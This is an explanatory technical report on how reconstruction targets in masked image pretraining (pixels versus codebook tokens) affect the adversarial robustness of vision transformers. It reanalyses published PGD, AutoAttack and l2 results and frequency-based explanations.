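# Reconstruction targets in masked image pretraining and their effect on adversarial robustness

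## What do masked pretraining, adversarial attacks and image frequency mean?

Masked image modelling pretrains a neural network on unlabelled images. The network receives part of an image and learns to predict the missing part. Methods differ mainly in the reconstruction target, which is what the network predicts for each missing piece. The target may be the raw pixel values, the index of an entry in a learned codebook, or a vector of features. After pretraining, engineers train the network further on a labelled task such as image classification.

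Adversarial robustness is how well the final classifier keeps giving the right label after somebody deliberately makes small changes to the images, usually too small for a person to notice. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that a network pretrained on pixel targets is much easier to fool than networks pretrained on codebook indices. They attributed this to the pixel-pretrained network's reliance on medium- and high-frequency image content.

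### How a vision transformer reads an image

The networks in this report are vision transformers. Transformers came from language processing, where they operate on sequences of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a plain transformer also classifies images well when given a sequence of image patches. The usual input is a colour image of 224×224 pixels, divided into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is 16 pixels wide and 16 pixels high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.

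A learned matrix turns those 768 numbers into one vector per patch. The network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid, which it would otherwise have no information about. The 196 vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in the base-sized model with 16-pixel patches (ViT-B/16). In each block, an attention layer mixes information between patches at any distance, with weights that depend on their content, and a small fully connected network then transforms each vector separately. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) note in *Teaching Matters* that the number of vectors stays the same from the first block to the last, whereas older convolutional networks usually reduce the number of positions as they get deeper. This suits masked prediction, since the output still has one vector for every patch position. Most vision transformers also have one extra vector, the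 class token, which belongs to no patch and feeds the final classifier.

### One pretraining step

One example is the masked autoencoder (MAE), described by He, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. It removes 75% of the patches at random, or 147 of 196. The encoder, a vision transformer, processes only the remaining 49. A second, smaller transformer, the decoder, receives the 49 encoded vectors together with 147 copies of a learned placeholder, each marked with the position of a missing patch. It outputs 768 numbers for every hidden patch. The loss is the mean squared difference between those numbers and the true pixel values, computed only over the hidden patches. After each batch of images, the training program adjusts the weights of both networks to lower the loss. When pretraining ends, the encoder is kept and the decoder is discarded.

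Masked image pretraining methods hide a high share of patches because neighbouring pixels are so similar that a network could fill a single gap by extending the surroundings, without learning about objects or scenes. BERT, the language model that inspired these methods, typically hides only 15% of the words in a text.

In general form the loss is

L_rec = (1/|M|) · Σ_{i∈M} ℓ(ŷ_i, y_i)

where M is the set of hidden patches, y_i is the target that one computes from the original patch i, ŷ_i is the network's prediction from the masked image, and ℓ measures the error. (Some methods sum over the hidden patches where others average.) Huang and colleagues use the same framework and locate the main difference between the methods in y. The choice of y also settles what kind of ℓ makes sense: a squared or absolute error for continuous values, and cross-entropy for a choice among categories.

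The methods also differ in ways the formula doesn't show. MAE keeps placeholders out of the encoder, so the encoder processes only visible patches. BEiT and SimMIM, two methods from the same year, replace the hidden patches with placeholders in the encoder's input, and the encoder makes the predictions itself with only a light output layer on top. Walmer and colleagues note that BEiT's decoder is in effect part of the vision transformer, and that this strongly affects how the transformer's later layers behave.

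### The families of targets

Pixel targets are the simplest. One version of MAE predicts raw pixel values, and another uses per-patch normalisation, which subtracts the patch's mean from each value and divides by the patch's standard deviation. A patch of nearly even sky and a patch of high-contrast fur then have the same average brightness and the same spread of values. In He and colleagues' tests with the larger ViT-L, normalisation raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 84.9% to 85.4%, and Huang and colleagues describe MAE's target in the normalised form. *SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) predicts raw colour values using an absolute-error loss and hides larger squares than MAE does, at 32×32 pixels. Its default masking ratio of 60% comes from experiments with Swin, a transformer variant that merges patches as it gets deeper.

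The target can also be a hand-made feature. *Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2021) introduced MaskFeat, which predicts histograms of oriented gradients, a descriptor that predates deep learning. Differences between neighbouring pixels give the strength and direction of the brightness change at every point. Within each cell of 8×8 pixels, the descriptor sums these strengths into nine direction bins, then scales the histogram to unit length. A 16×16 patch has four cells, so with three colour channels the target has 4 × 9 × 3 = 108 numbers. These numbers describe the directions of edges, and the scaling removes most of the effect of lighting and contrast. Without the scaling, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

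With token targets, the model chooses from a fixed set of options for each hidden patch. In BEiT, by Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), a separate, already trained network called the tokenizer assigns each patch of the original image one of 8,192 codebook indices. The vision transformer outputs a probability for every index at each hidden position, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct index. A uniform guess gives a loss of ln 8,192, about 9.0. An index carries at most 13 bits, while a patch's 768 eight-bit values take up 6,144 bits, so a single index cannot preserve the patch's exact content.

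Not every codebook is purely about meaning, though. BEiT's tokenizer was trained to rebuild images from its indices. In *PeCo*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2021) argue that pixel-by-pixel error does not match human judgements of similarity, because blurring an image changes its pixels little but its appearance a great deal. Their tokenizer also turns each image region into a vector and replaces it with the nearest of 8,192 codebook entries, from which a decoder rebuilds the image. To the pixel error they add a penalty for differences between the deep features of the original and rebuilt images, which they extract with another pretrained vision transformer. PeCo then uses the same masked prediction task as BEiT with this new codebook.

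iBOT needs no tokenizer trained beforehand. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*, keep a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the weights in training. The teacher receives the whole image and the student receives the masked one. For each hidden patch the student must match the teacher's output, a probability distribution over 8,192 dimensions, so the target itself changes as training goes on. A second loss makes the class tokens agree across two differently cropped and coloured views of the image, which means that iBOT is only partly a masked prediction method.

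| Method | Target for each hidden patch | Loss | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Pixel values, raw or with per-patch normalisation | Squared error | 75% of patches, at random |
| SimMIM | Raw pixel values | Absolute error | 60% by default, random 32×32 squares |
| MaskFeat | Gradient histograms | Squared error | 40%, in blocks |
| BEiT | Index in a codebook of 8,192 entries | Cross-entropy | About 40%, in blocks |
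| PeCo | Index in a perceptually trained codebook of 8,192 entries | Cross-entropy | As in BEiT |
| iBOT | Output distribution of a slowly updated copy | Cross-entropy | In blocks; nothing hidden half the time, otherwise 10–50% |

The reconstruction target makes a modest difference to accuracy on ordinary images. Wei and colleagues pretrained ViT-B on several targets with the same recipe and reached 82.5% accuracy with pixels, 82.8% with BEiT's codebook indices and 83.6% with gradient histograms. For ViT-L, He and colleagues measured 85.4% with normalised pixels and 85.3% with codebook indices. These differences give little reason to expect a large gap under attack.

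### Why robustness is usually measured after fine-tuning

A pretrained encoder turns an image into a set of vectors but doesn't output a class label. To get a classifier, Bao and colleagues average the vectors, add a linear layer with one output per class, and train the whole network on labelled images, which is called fine-tuning. The alternative is to freeze the encoder and train only the small classifier on its outputs. In He and colleagues' default set-up, the ViT-L version of MAE reached 84.9% accuracy with fine-tuning and 73.5% with a frozen encoder.

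The usual attacks on a classifier succeed when they change the predicted label, and a pretrained model predicts no label until it is fine-tuned. Huang and colleagues consider the pretrained model difficult to evaluate for this kind of robustness, so they follow the common practice of attacking the fine-tuned model. The result then reflects both stages of training. Because fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, a difference in robust accuracy is evidence about pretraining only if all the models went through the same fine-tuning.

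### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Suppose that a classifier gives image x its correct label c. An adversarial example is an altered image z that remains within an agreed distance of x and yet receives another label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the conditions in a form equivalent to

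argmax_k g_k(z) ≠ c,  dist(x, z) ≤ ε,  z ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here g_k is the classifier's score for class k and ε is the perturbation budget. The last condition keeps z a valid image, with all n colour values between 0 and 1. For a 224×224 colour image, n is 150,528. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly afterwards.

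Two distances are common. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so an l∞ budget lets the attacker change every value in the image, each by no more than ε. The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an l2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes. The same number allows very different changes under the two distances. Changing all 150,528 values by 1/255 gives an l∞ distance of 1/255 and an l2 distance of about 1.52. With an l2 budget of 1.52, the attacker could instead change just two colour values from 0 to 1.

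Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides by 255 before the image reaches the network. A change of 1/255 is one step on that scale, about 0.4% of the range, so a value of 128 may become 127 or 129. Huang and colleagues report results at 1/255 and at 0.5/255. An ordinary eight-bit file cannot record half a step, so an attacker with the smaller budget has to feed the numbers to the network directly. Both budgets are small compared with one of Croce and Hein's examples, which allows 0.031, or nearly eight steps, on the tiny images of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

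### How the attacks work

Most attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's weights and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss for the correct label. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the l∞ update as

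x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x^(t), y)) )

L is the loss for the correct label y, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. For example, if a colour value starts at 128 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget ε of 1 and α of 0.25, a gradient that stays positive raises it to 128.25, 128.5, 128.75 and then 129, where the projection keeps it. If the gradient becomes negative, the value moves back down. The l2 version uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, and scales down the whole perturbation when its length exceeds ε.

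PGD often starts from a random point within the budget. Without the random start, it is the basic iterative method, listed in results tables as BIM. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) explains this relationship, calling the method I-FGSM. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up better as a guide to training than to testing, for reasons discussed under gradient masking.

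The momentum attack, from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), replaces the current gradient with a running sum:

g ← μ · g + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The attack then steps in the direction of sign(g). The rule divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to g, so g accumulates directions and no single large gradient can dominate it. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients g retains. Accumulating gradients steadies the path and helps it escape poor local maxima, and the resulting images also tend to fool networks other than the one under attack. Papers abbreviate the attack as MI-FGSM or MIM, but MIM also commonly stands for masked image modelling.

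Carlini and Wagner's attack, C&W, turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that works. In the form that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives, the attacker picks a wrong label t and minimises

‖x − x′‖₂² + c · max(0, max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′))

with Z_i as the network's raw score for class i. (The constant c here is a weight, not a label.) The second term is the margin by which t still loses to the best other class. Once t has caught up, that term is zero and only the size of the change remains to be reduced. The attacker repeats the search with different values of c to find the smallest successful change. The original attack therefore has no fixed ε, but one can also run PGD on a margin loss of this type, as Croce and Hein do, and keep the usual budget.

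Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid this hand-tuning. It combines four attacks that need no adjustment to the model being tested. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, and both set their step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the classifier, up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so robust accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than under the strongest of the four. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy fell by over 10 points for 13 of them. They proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports accuracy under AutoAttack and covered more than 120 defences according to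 *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack can fail because the classifier is stable, or because the gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist within the perturbation budget. The second case is called gradient masking, and a table of robust accuracies does not distinguish it from the first.

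High confidence alone can make a classifier's gradient vanish, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. With cross-entropy loss, the weight on each part of the gradient depends on the probability the network gives to the wrong classes. If the raw scores of two classes differ by 2, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.12, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but lowers that probability to around 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant. One of AutoAttack's two PGD variants uses a loss that such rescaling doesn't change.

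The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) names three other causes: operations that have no proper derivative, randomness in the network or its input, and very deep chains of computation in which gradients shrink or blow up. The problem was widespread among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examines nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and reports circumventing seven. A comparison of pretraining methods runs the same risk, even though none of them is meant as a defence, because one method may yield more confident classifiers than another. If PGD, attacks with other losses and attacks without gradients give similar results, a difference in measured robustness is less likely to come from this problem.

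### Image frequency

Frequency describes how fast brightness varies from pixel to pixel. A slow change across the whole sky is low frequency, and the weave of a fabric is high frequency. The Fourier transform measures how much of each an image contains. For one colour channel x of height H and width W, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, write it as

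F(u, v) = Σ_h Σ_w x(h, w) · e^(−2πi(uh/H + vw/W))

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine wave and a sine wave that complete u cycles down the image and v cycles across it. The transform multiplies the image by this pattern pixel by pixel and adds up the products, which give a large sum if the image contains the pattern and mostly cancel if it doesn't. This sum is a complex number whose size gives the wave's strength and whose angle gives the position of its crests. The transform loses no information, so the inverse transform can rebuild the image from its waves.

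The cosine transform also splits an image into frequencies, but it uses only cosines, so its coefficients are real numbers. Its usual display has the lowest frequency in the top left corner and the highest in the bottom right, whereas Fourier spectra usually have the lowest in the centre.

A row of four pixels with values 124, 96, 84 and 96 can illustrate the Fourier decomposition. Their average is 100. To find the fastest possible alternation, we multiply the values by +1, −1, +1 and −1 and add them, which gives 124 − 96 + 84 − 96 = 16. Dividing by the four pixels gives 4, so the row contains an alternating part of +4, −4, +4, −4. Subtracting it leaves a smooth part of 120, 100, 80, 100, which is the average plus a single slow wave that swings 20 up and 20 down. Adding the two parts returns the original row.

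Low-pass filtering keeps the smooth part of an image and discards the rest. The filter computes the image's two-dimensional Fourier transform, places the zero frequency at the centre of the spectrum, sets every coefficient outside a circle of radius r around the centre to zero, and transforms back. A high-pass filter keeps the coefficients outside the circle instead. According to Xie and colleagues, the low-pass image mostly shows colours and smooth structure, and the high-pass image mostly outlines.

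The radius is a cutoff measured in cycles per image width. On a 224-pixel image, a radius of 16 removes waves of 16 or more cycles, which repeat every 14 pixels or faster. This leaves only about 800 of the 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel, roughly 1.6%. The fastest wave along either axis flips from one pixel to the next and has 112 cycles per image width. No natural boundary separates low from medium or high frequencies, so any claim that a network uses "high-frequency" content depends on the radius chosen. Researchers therefore often filter the images at several radii and record the classifier's accuracy at each.

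## How much easier is a pixel-trained model to fool?

Huang and colleagues compared five classifiers that share the ViT-B/16 architecture. Three used masked pretraining, MAE with a pixel target and BEiT and PeCo with token targets. These three were pretrained for 800 epochs, or passes over the training images, and then fine-tuned for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1k, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The other two, included for reference, are a supervised model trained on the labels without pretraining and MoCo v3. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method with no reconstruction target, in which the network learns to give matching outputs for two altered versions of the same image.

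The table below gives the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly under PGD, BIM and the momentum attack, each run for 20 steps, and under AutoAttack, all at an l∞ budget of 0.5/255. The last column is the PGD score divided by clean accuracy.

| Model | Clean | PGD | BIM | Momentum | AutoAttack | Share of clean accuracy left after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 32.7 | 6.1 | 32% |
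| MoCo v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 36.6 | 7.8 | 39% |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 30.6 | 4.5 | 30% |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 31.0 | 35.9 | 3.9 | 37% |
| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 19.7 | 1.6 | 17% |

MAE has the second-best clean accuracy and by far the worst accuracy under attack. Of every 100 images it classifies correctly, PGD makes it misclassify about 83, compared with 70 for BEiT and 63 for PeCo. Differences in clean accuracy explain little of this gap, since all five models are within three points of one another on clean images.

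The agreement between PGD and BIM adds little evidence, because BIM is PGD without the random start. The momentum attack follows the same kind of gradient, though it is somewhat weaker here, so the three columns are nearly repeats of the same test.

At a budget of 1/255 the scores are much lower, and MAE is still at the bottom:

| Model | PGD | BIM | Momentum | AutoAttack | C&W | Share of clean accuracy left after PGD |
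|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.8 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 11% |
| MoCo v3 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 0.4 | 25.2 | 14% |
| BEiT | 6.9 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 8% |
| PeCo | 13.1 | 13.3 | 15.9 | 0.1 | 24.0 | 16% |
| MAE | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2% |

Huang and colleagues list the C&W scores under the 1/255 budget, but a later caption in the same paper lists only PGD, BIM, the momentum attack and AutoAttack as sharing that budget, and the original C&W attack has no fixed budget. Comparing models within the C&W column is therefore safer than comparing C&W with the other attacks. In that column, MAE keeps 5.9%, while the other four models keep between 18.6% and 25.2%.

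Huang and colleagues conclude that BEiT and PeCo are about as robust as the supervised model, and that MoCo v3 is slightly more robust than all the masked methods. The claim about MoCo v3 holds at 0.5/255, but at 1/255 PeCo scores higher under PGD, BIM and the momentum attack.

The best-known number from Huang and colleagues' paper is the "11.5% drop" marked for MAE under PGD in its opening chart. The chart's vertical axis runs from 38% to 54%, but none of the five models scores above 32.1% under PGD in the two tables above. The chart must therefore come from a milder attack than the tables do, and its caption doesn't include the attack budget. The tables are better to cite.

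### How strong were the PGD runs?

A PGD score is an upper limit on robustness, since a stronger attack may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. At 0.5/255, the supervised model's accuracy was 26.2% under PGD but only 6.1% under AutoAttack. At least 77% of the images that survived PGD therefore had an adversarial example within that perturbation limit. The same calculation gives at least 76% for MoCo v3, 82% for BEiT, 88% for PeCo and 89% for MAE.

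So the 20-step attacks were weak against every model in the comparison. The PGD column measures how often one particular search succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate models with PGD, warns that such scores are particularly sensitive to the attack's configuration and implementation. The scores alone don't show why PGD missed so much. It may have needed more steps or a different step size, or gradient masking may have contributed.

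PGD and AutoAttack gave much closer results in a separate benchmark, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023). It tested 55 ImageNet classifiers, including an adversarially trained ViT-B. With a budget of 4/255, that model had 52.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 49.7% under AutoAttack. The difference is 2.5 points, compared with about 20 points for Huang and colleagues' supervised model. The smaller gap is probably due partly to the extra PGD steps and partly to the adversarial training.

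MAE still ranks last under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. At 0.5/255, BEiT's lead over MAE falls from 10.7 percentage points under PGD to 2.9 under AutoAttack, but the ratio of their scores rises from 1.7 to 2.8. The ratio is more informative here because point differences have to become small as scores approach zero, though it is also more sensitive to small errors.

PeCo ranks second under PGD, well ahead of BEiT and the supervised model, but fourth under AutoAttack, behind both. Much of its apparent advantage was specific to that PGD run. This matters for the argument about targets because PeCo's codebook was meant to carry more meaning than BEiT's, and the PGD scores alone would suggest that a more meaningful codebook makes a model more robust.

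The AutoAttack gap between MAE and BEiT is unlikely to come from the choice of test images. Even if the scores came from only 1,000 images, the sample size Liu and colleagues used to reduce computation, the gap would be nearly four standard errors. The 0.6-point difference between BEiT and PeCo would be too small to distinguish from chance on a sample of that size. Huang and colleagues report one score per method, with no spread across repeated training runs, so the effect of chance in training is unknown.

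### What a ranking of fragile models can mean

Under AutoAttack at 1/255, which allows each colour value to change by a single step, MoCo v3 has the highest accuracy of the five models, at 0.4%. BEiT and MAE both score 0.0%. None of the five is secure against this attack, and choosing BEiT over MAE would not change that. The adversarially trained ViT-B still classifies about half the images correctly at 4/255, though its clean accuracy is lower, at 74.7%.

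The ranking still gives some information about how far images are from an error. Each image has a smallest change that causes an error, and a model with lower robust accuracy at a given budget has more images whose smallest change falls within that budget. Liu and colleagues estimate this smallest change directly, using a binary search over budgets for each image, and then plot accuracy against budget. Huang and colleagues' result can be read as showing that MAE's correctly classified images tend to lie closer to an error than those of the other models.

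A single budget gives one point on such a curve, and curves can cross. Liu and colleagues describe two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-152, a convolutional network. At 4/255 one keeps 46.7% accuracy and the other 41.0%, but at 8/255 their order reverses. They also say that different choices of budget led to a public disagreement over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Crossing curves are a serious concern for the order among the other four models, but less so for MAE, which is last at both l∞ budgets wherever the attack leaves any accuracy to compare.

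### The l2 results

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with l2 budgets. In the supplement to their paper they set the budget for PGD, BIM and the momentum attack to

ε · √(C × H × W)

where C is the number of colour channels and H and W are the image's height and width. For a 224×224 colour image the square root is about 388, so their values of 0.001 and 0.005 correspond to l2 distances of about 0.39 and 1.94. AutoAttack has its own budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, and its columns are therefore not comparable with the ones beside them.

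| Model | PGD, 0.39 | BIM, 0.39 | Momentum, 0.39 | AutoAttack, 0.2 | PGD, 1.94 | BIM, 1.94 | Momentum, 1.94 | AutoAttack, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 58.7 | 55.8 | 39.3 | 13.7 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 61.1 | 59.9 | 46.4 | 20.9 | 0.2 | 21.5 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| BEiT | 64.8 | 53.9 | 40.8 | 19.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| PeCo | 64.7 | 56.4 | 41.5 | 15.9 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
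| MAE | 58.4 | 46.3 | 28.9 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Under PGD at the smaller budget, MAE and the supervised model are nearly tied, at 58.4% and 58.7%. This tie is weak evidence against the l∞ result because PGD is the weakest attack at that budget. MAE trails the supervised model by 9.5 points under BIM and by 10.4 points under the momentum attack. AutoAttack also shows that PGD failed on most of the images where it could have succeeded. The supervised model keeps only 13.7% under AutoAttack at a distance of 0.2, and any change within 0.2 is also within 0.39, so the model cannot truly keep 58.7% at 0.39.

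At the larger budget, 1.94, PGD reduces the supervised model's accuracy to 0.2%, while BIM reduces it only to 20.8%. The two attacks differ only in PGD's random start, and their results are never more than 0.3 points apart in the l∞ tables. At the smaller budget, BIM is the stronger attack on all five models. The random start is unlikely to explain these gaps. Different step sizes or implementations are more plausible causes, but the supplement does not explain the discrepancy. The accuracies under BIM at 1.94 are certainly too high, since AutoAttack had already reduced the supervised model to 4.3% at a budget of 0.3.

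The l2 AutoAttack scores are the best evidence in the comparison, because AutoAttack is the strongest attack and, at a perturbation size of 0.2, the models' accuracy has not yet fallen close to zero. At that size, MAE keeps 5.9% accuracy, against 13.7% for the supervised model, 15.9% for PeCo and 19.2% for BEiT.

Interpolating between the two budgets gives a rough estimate of how much easier MAE is to fool. An attacker would need a distance of about 0.28 to reduce the supervised model's accuracy to MAE's 5.9%, and about 0.29 for PeCo. BEiT's accuracy is still 6.8% at 0.3, so it would require a slightly larger distance. The other models therefore withstand changes roughly 40 to 50% larger than MAE does. This estimate applies only to the few images still classified correctly at these budgets, and it could be different for the rest.

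Huang and colleagues report 17 columns of attack results across the two distances, and MAE is last or joint last in every one. The attacks share models and images, so these results are much weaker evidence than 17 independent tests would be. The token-trained models don't rank consistently against the supervised one. Under AutoAttack, BEiT does worse than the supervised model with the l∞ distance and better with the l2 distance. The data are stronger evidence of a weakness specific to MAE than of any benefit from token targets.

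### Evaluations by other groups

Xie and colleagues, in their work on masked frequency modelling, found MAE less robust than supervised training. They pretrained a ViT-B/16 with MAE for 300 epochs, using the official code. After fine-tuning, it reached 82.9% accuracy on clean images, compared with 81.8% for the supervised model, but 11.2% under PGD, compared with 21.2%. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, MAE scored 38.9% and the supervised model 46.3%. The supervised PGD score differs from both of Huang and colleagues' figures, so the attack settings evidently differ too, and scores are comparable only within each study.

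Their table has no token-trained model, but it does include networks trained to rebuild images from noisy or low-resolution copies. These kept 24.3% and 21.5% accuracy under PGD, no worse than the supervised model, which counts against the claim that reconstructing image content in itself harms robustness. However, the researchers measured the reconstruction error on the image's frequency spectrum, not directly on its pixels.

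ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 2.1% under PGD when pretrained with SimMIM's pixel target, against 3.4% with supervised training. All the other pretraining tasks in that comparison also scored below supervised training, so the result is weak evidence about pixel targets in particular.

*Correlational Image Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2023) reports supervised and MAE scores that match those of Xie and colleagues to the last digit on all six robustness tests, so they apparently come from the same measurements and don't add another replication.

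In a separate test with AutoAttack, Liu and colleagues report that MAE lowers adversarial robustness compared with normal supervised training, especially at larger perturbation budgets, and that MoCo v3 raises it. Both findings agree with those of Huang and colleagues, though Liu's MoCo v3 model was a ResNet-50. The supervised ViT-B in Liu's benchmark is weak, with 75.8% clean accuracy compared with MAE's 83.6%. Liu and colleagues also observe that several normally trained models with high clean accuracy lose accuracy faster as the budget grows, so some of MAE's steep decline may be part of a wider pattern.

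Whether MAE beats supervised training can depend on how strong the supervised model is. In Liu and colleagues' results on ImageNet-C, a set of images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, MAE has a mean corruption error of 50.6, much better than their supervised model's 65.7. Xie and colleagues used a stronger supervised model, which scored 48.5 and beat MAE's 52.3. Under adversarial attack, MAE does worse than both supervised models, so the conclusion that it is less robust to attack than supervised training is fairly secure.

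More recent work mostly addresses related questions. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) covers methods such as MoCo v3, which learn to tell images apart rather than reconstruct them. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned MAE stays above 80% accuracy under the strongest blur tested, and at 60.8% with 90% of the most attended patches removed. Neither blurring nor patch removal follows the gradient of the loss, so a network can tolerate both and still fail under PGD. *Beyond Pretrained Features* reports that pretraining on noisy images gives better adversarial robustness than masked pretraining, but that comparison does not test pixel targets against token targets.

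Several groups support the claim that MAE is easier to fool than a supervised model, but only Huang and colleagues support the claim that pixel targets do worse than token targets. They compared one pixel-trained model with two token-trained ones, and the models also differ in their masking and decoders. I found no independent test of MAE against BEiT or PeCo from any year through 2026.

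## Do pixel-trained models rely more on fine image detail?

Huang and colleagues' explanation of MAE's weakness depends on the claim that MAE relies unusually heavily on medium and high image frequencies. Two tests on their fine-tuned models support this claim. Most of the other evidence compares masked pretraining with contrastive pretraining, rather than comparing reconstruction targets. Some of it measures frequency inside the network instead of in the image.

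### Removing fine detail from the image

Huang and colleagues applied low-pass filters of several radii to random images from the ImageNet-1k validation set and measured each model's accuracy. MAE did worse on the filtered images than the other masked methods and the supervised model. Only PeCo beats MAE on unfiltered images, so lower baseline accuracy can't explain most of this result. The paper shows the result only as curves, which makes the size of the gap harder to cite than its direction.

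MAE's accuracy may be lower because it normally relies more on fine detail and so loses more when that detail is removed. Alternatively, a filter with a sharp cutoff also adds faint ripples beside strong edges, and MAE may lose more accuracy on images that look unlike its training data. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in both cases MAE is worse at recognising objects from coarse structure alone.

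Huang and colleagues define a boundary between low and medium frequencies only for their proposed defence, where they count everything within a radius of one eighth of the image size as low. On a 224-pixel image, this radius is 28 cycles per image width, or one cycle every 8 pixels. About 5% of the Fourier coefficients lie inside that circle, so "medium and high" covers the other 95%.

People also use some of that content. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) asked 14 people to sort low-contrast grey images into 16 categories while noise covered one frequency band at a time. Noise centred between 28 and 56 cycles per image typically impaired recognition most. A network that needs content above 28 cycles per image may therefore be using detail that people use too.

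Tests with ordinary image damage give mixed results. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* found that a fine-tuned MAE tolerates strong blur but loses accuracy more steeply under noise. Blur removes high frequencies, while independent noise on every pixel mostly adds them, with about 95% of its energy outside the radius of 28. This suggests that adding high-frequency content harms MAE more than removing it. But the strengths of blur and noise have no common scale, and MAE's score alone doesn't show whether BEiT would do better.

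A more recent experiment removes the low frequencies instead. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, kept only frequencies of at least 32 cycles per image and trained a linear classifier on the outputs of frozen encoders, with 16 filtered images per class. They report averages over 11 datasets:

| Frozen encoder | Accuracy on high frequencies alone | Share of clean accuracy |
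|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | 49.5% | 60% |
| SigLIP | 44.7% | 54% |
| CLIP | 36.7% | 49% |

CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, and the two DINO models learned from images alone. Because the classifier was trained on filtered images, its accuracy measures how much class information the encoder retains from fine detail, not how much a classifier would rely on that detail when the whole image is available. None of the four encoders learned by predicting pixels, so an encoder can retain a lot of fine detail without a pixel target. The experiment didn't include MAE.

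### Which frequencies change the loss most?

In their second test, Huang and colleagues converted images with the cosine transform and computed the gradient of the classification loss with respect to each coefficient. A large absolute value means that a small change to that coefficient would change the loss a lot. The heat maps show relatively larger gradients at medium and high frequencies for MAE than for the other models. These maps also come from fine-tuned models.

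The chain rule shows what such a map contains. Let C be the matrix of the cosine transform in its usual scaling, which preserves lengths, so that the coefficients of image x are s = Cx. Then

∇ₛL = C · ∇ₓL

Each map is therefore the ordinary pixel gradient, split by frequency. PGD steps along the sign of the same gradient, so the maps nearly describe the attack itself. They show at which frequencies small changes affect MAE most, but they are not independent evidence of why the attack works.

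Sensitivity to a frequency also differs from reliance on it. To first order, deleting a coefficient sₖ from the image changes the loss by

−sₖ · ∂L/∂sₖ

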